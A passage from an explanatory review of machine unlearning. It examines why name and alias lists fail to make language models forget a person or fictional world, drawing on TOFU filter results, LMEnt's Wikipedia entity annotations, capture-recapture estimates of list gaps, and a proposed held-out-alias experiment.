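|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | 100% | 94% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 97.5% | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5% | 99.5% | 92.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97% | 99% | 97% | 93% |

Name matching did so well because nearly every TOFU question is about one author and names that author. Thaker and colleagues point this out, and think keyword matching is unlikely to work in general. Even on these favourable questions, name matching missed about 32 (8%) of the 400 about the 20 listed authors.

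The filters based on language models could in principle catch a description, since they classify text by its subject. But Llama-2-7B was too crude a filter. With 20 authors on its list, it blocked most questions about them, but the system then correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions about everyone else.

An output filter also needs enough text to examine. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the answers were single letters, so Thaker and colleagues had to filter the questions instead. A name filter would miss the *ShadowBench* questions whether it checked the questions or the answers, because neither the question nor the correct option contains the person's name.

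### A measured case: finding every mention in Wikipedia

The best evidence on how much a list of names misses comes from *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025), a project unrelated to unlearning. To find out exactly which passages of a model's training data mention which entity, such as a person, place or team, the researchers annotated English Wikipedia with 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities. They then trained small language models on the text.

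Hyperlinks supplied 115 million of the mentions. Entity-linking software, which matches names to the right Wikipedia article, supplied 203 million. Coreference software, which Liu and colleagues also used, supplied 310 million, including pronouns, short forms and indirect phrases, but also many plain names. These figures add up to more than the total of 400 million because the sources overlap. Hyperlinks and entity linking together supplied at most 318 million, so at least 82 million, or about a fifth of the total, came from coreference alone.

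The researchers' example is the article on Josh Allen, a quarterback for the Buffalo Bills. The article first gives the team's full name, then calls it "Buffalo", and later "the team". It also uses "Buffalo" for the city, where Allen is a spokesperson for a children's hospital. If a developer wanted a model to forget the team, leaving "Buffalo" off the list would miss a reference to the team, and including it would also affect references to the city. No list of words can separate the two uses, because only the rest of the sentence shows which one is meant.

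Gottesman and colleagues then tested how well different searches find the passages that mention an entity. For 1,000 entities, they compared their annotations with four ordinary text searches. Two searched only for the standard name, and two also searched for every alias listed in Wikidata. One search in each pair was case-sensitive. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to judge whether the passages really mentioned the entity.

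| Search | Share of retrieved passages that mention the entity |
|---|---|
| Annotated mentions | 97% or more |
| Standard name, capitals matter | 84% |
| Standard name and aliases, capitals ignored | 27% |

The last two figures come from the deepest searches, which kept the most passages for each entity. Adding aliases made the results worse, whether or not matching was case-sensitive, because different entities can share an alias. For example, Wikidata's aliases for Buffalo, New York, include "The Queen City" and "City of Light", which are also nicknames for other cities.

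This is stronger evidence about noise than about completeness. To compare two methods, the researchers drew at most 100 passages per entity from each method's results and counted the correct ones. A search with aliases could find more correct passages in total and still score lower because it also returned many wrong ones. The test also doesn't measure how many mentions all the methods missed. The researchers checked 112 annotated mentions by hand and found three errors, but that check covered only mentions the software had found.

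Even the judge had trouble with indirect mentions. When Gottesman and colleagues left out coreference, the annotated search performed almost as well as it did with it. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging a passage with no explicit mention. One passage refers to Donald Trump only through the words "his Mexico City Policy", and a reader who hasn't seen the earlier part of the article can't easily tell who "his" refers to.

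The annotations for Buffalo, New York, include "his hometown" and "a town on the banks of Lake Erie", which no table of aliases contains. The software could link these phrases to Buffalo because other words in the same article pointed to the city. A chatbot user can type such a phrase without naming the place, and then the software has nothing to connect it to. Coreference software can therefore produce a nearly complete list of references for a finished document, but not for prompts that people haven't written yet.

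One of the study's findings supports using lists of names. The researchers examined how training passages referred to the two entities in a fact, such as a person and a birthplace. For facts that the one-billion-parameter model got right, a slightly higher share of the relevant training steps used standard names for both entities, rather than aliases or pronouns, than for facts it got wrong. The difference was clearest for pairs that appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, and absent for pairs with ten or fewer. If models learn mostly from passages that use standard names, a list of those names would cover most of the text they learn from. The finding is only a correlation so far, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing for a causal effect by replacing indirect mentions with explicit ones in the training data.

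### Why descriptions outrun any list

An alias works only if people share it, and people write down the aliases they share. Wikidata records aliases, Wikipedia keeps redirect pages for them, and fans compile their own lists. A patient developer could probably collect nearly all of a person's established aliases as of a given date.

The list would then become outdated as people coined new names. A model can't have learned a nickname coined after its training data ended, but its successor may learn it. Some new aliases work immediately because a reader can figure out who they refer to. A model can make sense of "Harry P., the wizard" even if nobody has written it before.

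A description needs no shared convention. Anyone who knows some facts about a person can combine them, and the number of combinations of *k* facts out of *n* is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

Ten facts can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 triples. Fifty facts, which is not many for a famous author, give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Each combination can also be worded in any number of ways.

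A few facts can be enough to identify someone, though not every combination is. Suppose a model has information on a million people, and each fact is true of one in 1,000 of them. One fact leaves 1,000 candidates. Two unrelated facts leave about one, and a third nearly always rules out everyone else. Real facts are often related, as writing novels and winning prizes for them are, so it may take a few more.

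Sometimes one fact is enough to identify a person. Maharjan and Liu built *ShadowBench* from such facts and checked them by hand. In a sample of ten people, they kept about 2% of 2,697 sentences from Wikipedia. Each fact about a person could serve as the clue to every other, so a person with *N* facts yields *N* × (*N* − 1) questions, or 90 questions for ten facts.

Shostack illustrated the difficulty with Mark Russinovich, one of the method's inventors. Russinovich is known for the book *Windows Internals* and as a discoverer of the Sony rootkit, hidden software that some Sony music CDs installed on buyers' computers. Suppose a model has been trained to forget him, and it mentions the book when prompted about a discoverer of the rootkit. Shostack wondered whether that should count as remembering Russinovich, since neither the prompt nor the answer contains his name.

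If a developer added "Sony rootkit" and "Windows Internals" to the list, the model would lose part of what it knows about a famous episode in computer security and a technical book. A request to forget one man doesn't justify either loss. Shostack thought testers could devise sensible prompts for well-known people, but that it would be hard to turn these into a formal test or extend them to ordinary people. The developer may also not know which facts identify a private person, and would have to find out by collecting more personal information about someone who has asked for less of it to be held.

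### What each extra entry costs

Longer lists match more unrelated text. "Harry" is also a prince's name, and "the team" could be any team. A false match causes a filter to block a harmless answer, or name replacement to train the model on altered text about somebody else. Software that considers context can avoid many of these errors, but it has to judge each mention, so it is no longer as simple as a list.

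Listing things the model never knew can also do damage. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a model ten facts about each of 20 invented authors and withheld five more. They then used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten known facts. In a second run, they added the five unknown facts to the removal request. After 60 steps, the average probability of the answers they wanted to remove was 0.31 in the first run and 0.29 in the second, so adding the unknown facts barely improved removal. But the probability of correct answers about other authors fell from 0.995 to 0.66 in the first run and to 0.41 in the second.

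Name replacement may be less sensitive to this. If a model has learned nothing about an alias, its predictions for the text with the alias should already resemble its predictions for the text with a generic name, so training on the generic-name predictions will change little. Nobody seems to have measured this.

Kim and colleagues recommend asking the model about the target repeatedly and building the removal request from its consistent answers. Applied to names, this would mean trying each candidate alias on the original model and listing only those it connects to the target. The task becomes much smaller because the list doesn't have to include every name people have ever used for the target. The method helps less with descriptions, because a model may be able to identify someone from two facts that never appeared together in its training data, so the developer would have to try combinations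 of facts as well.

### Estimating the gap from two lists

For aliases and other fixed terms, one can estimate how many are missing from a list without finding them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They tag one catch, release it, and see what share of the next catch has tags.

Suppose that two people independently list the distinctive terms in the Harry Potter novels. One list has 1,500 terms, the other has 1,200, and 900 terms appear on both. The second list contains 900 of the 1,500 terms on the first, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all the terms that exist, the total is

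$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{1{,}500 \times 1{,}200}{900} = 2{,}000$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of shared terms. Together the lists contain 1,500 + 1,200 − 900 = 1,800 different terms, so about 200 are on neither. (The numbers are invented.)

The calculation assumes that all terms are equally easy to find, but far more people will think of "Hogwarts" than of a spell that somebody casts once. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 easy terms and 2,000 hard ones. The first person finds all of the easy terms and 25% of the hard ones, and the second finds 80% of the easy terms and 20% of the hard ones.

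| | Easy terms | Hard terms | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| In existence | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| On the first list | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| On the second list | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| On both | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| On neither | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the formula still gives 2,000 terms with 200 missing, but 1,200 are actually missing. Easy terms inflate the overlap, which makes both lists look more thorough than they are.

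Two lists from similar language models would have the same problem, only worse, since models trained on much the same text tend to omit the same things. The estimate is best treated as a minimum, but a large minimum is enough to show that a list is inadequate. Zaradoukas and colleagues had several models write lists for Stephen King and could have compared the overlaps, though the limit on the number of items would have distorted the result.

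No version of this calculation works for descriptions. It estimates the size of a fixed collection, and people can always make up another description.

### Whether forgetting spreads beyond the list

A defender of name replacement can accept all this and still argue that the list doesn't need to be complete. Eldan and Russinovich intended training on 1,500 terms to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. If it does, the gaps in the list don't matter.

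Some evidence supports this. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the unlearned model answered "Emily" when given a description of Hermione that didn't name her. The results of Nishida and colleagues also suggest that models share some knowledge between different names for a subject. If so, training on one name should affect the others.

Kim and colleagues' first run gives reason not to assume that forgetting will spread beyond the targeted facts. They tried to make the model forget five of the ten facts it had learned about each author, then checked the other five.

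| Average probability of the correct answer | Before | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the removal request | 0.995 | 0.312 |
| Other facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 |
| Facts about authors to be kept | 0.995 | 0.658 |

The omitted facts became less likely under the model, but only about as much as facts about people unrelated to the request. Without the last row, general damage to the model would have looked like forgetting that had spread to them.

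The experiment doesn't refute the defender of name replacement. It tested whether forgetting one fact makes a model forget others, while the dispute over lists is about whether forgetting a fact under one name makes the model forget it under another. Kim and colleagues also used gradient ascent rather than name replacement, and their model had learned its facts from a small set of questions and answers. It may have stored those facts more separately than a model stores what it learns about a real author from thousands of documents.

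A direct test would hold some aliases out of the training, just as researchers hold out examples to see whether a model has learned a general rule.

1. Collect as many aliases of each target as possible, and ask the original model the same factual questions under each one. Keep the combinations of alias and question that it answers correctly.
2. Divide the aliases at random into a listed group and a held-out group.
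3. Unlearn the target with a list that contains the listed group only.
4. Repeat the questions under both groups of aliases, along with questions about people the model should remember, selected in the same way.
5. Divide the aliases differently and run the whole procedure again.

The first step provides the control that the nine-alias test lacked. It also keeps facts that the model can recall only under an alias.

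Let Δ be the fall in accuracy for each group of questions. The share of the forgetting that spreads is then

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{held-out}} - \Delta_{\text{others}}}{\Delta_{\text{listed}} - \Delta_{\text{others}}}$$

A value of *S* near 1 would mean that listing the held-out aliases would have made little difference, and a value near 0 would mean that forgetting hardly extends beyond the listed aliases. Suppose that accuracy falls from 100% to 15% under the listed aliases, to 50% under the held-out ones and to 95% for other people. Then *S* = (50 − 5) / (85 − 5), or about 0.56. Kim and colleagues subtract general damage in the same way. For the spread of forgetting from requested facts to omitted ones, the probabilities in their table would give an *S* of about 0.10, and their scores for overlap in wording would give 0.02.

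The researcher needs to test the held-out aliases in two ways. In one version, they stay in the training text without a replacement, as they would if a developer had overlooked them. An unreplaced epithet can keep its old label, so training may preserve the link that it should break. In the other version, the researcher deletes the sentences that contain the aliases, so any forgetting under those aliases must have come from the rest of the text. A large difference between the two results would mean that overlooked aliases hinder forgetting.

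Descriptions can go through the same procedure, with some combinations of facts in the training material and others held out. They also need questions that give the description and ask for the name. Research on models that process both pictures and text already uses a similar design. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) pairs questions that ask for the same fact and differ only in how they identify the subject, so that a tester can unlearn through one kind and test with the other. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) reports its four kinds of question separately because forgetting by one route doesn't imply forgetting by another. Averaging results over aliases and descriptions would also hide differences between routes.

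The number of aliases matters more than the number of questions. Twenty questions about "Pepe Batlle" mostly test one alias, because a model that doesn't connect the name with the man will fail nearly all of them. Few private people have enough aliases for a random division to mean much, so the test would have to pool many targets. Harry Potter's world is better suited to it. A researcher could remove 300 of the 1,500 entries at random, repeat the fine-tuning and question the model about the removed terms. Every run could use the same reinforced model, since it doesn't depend on the list. Eldan and Russinovich report about one GPU-hour for the fine-tuning, so ten runs would take less than a day on one GPU.
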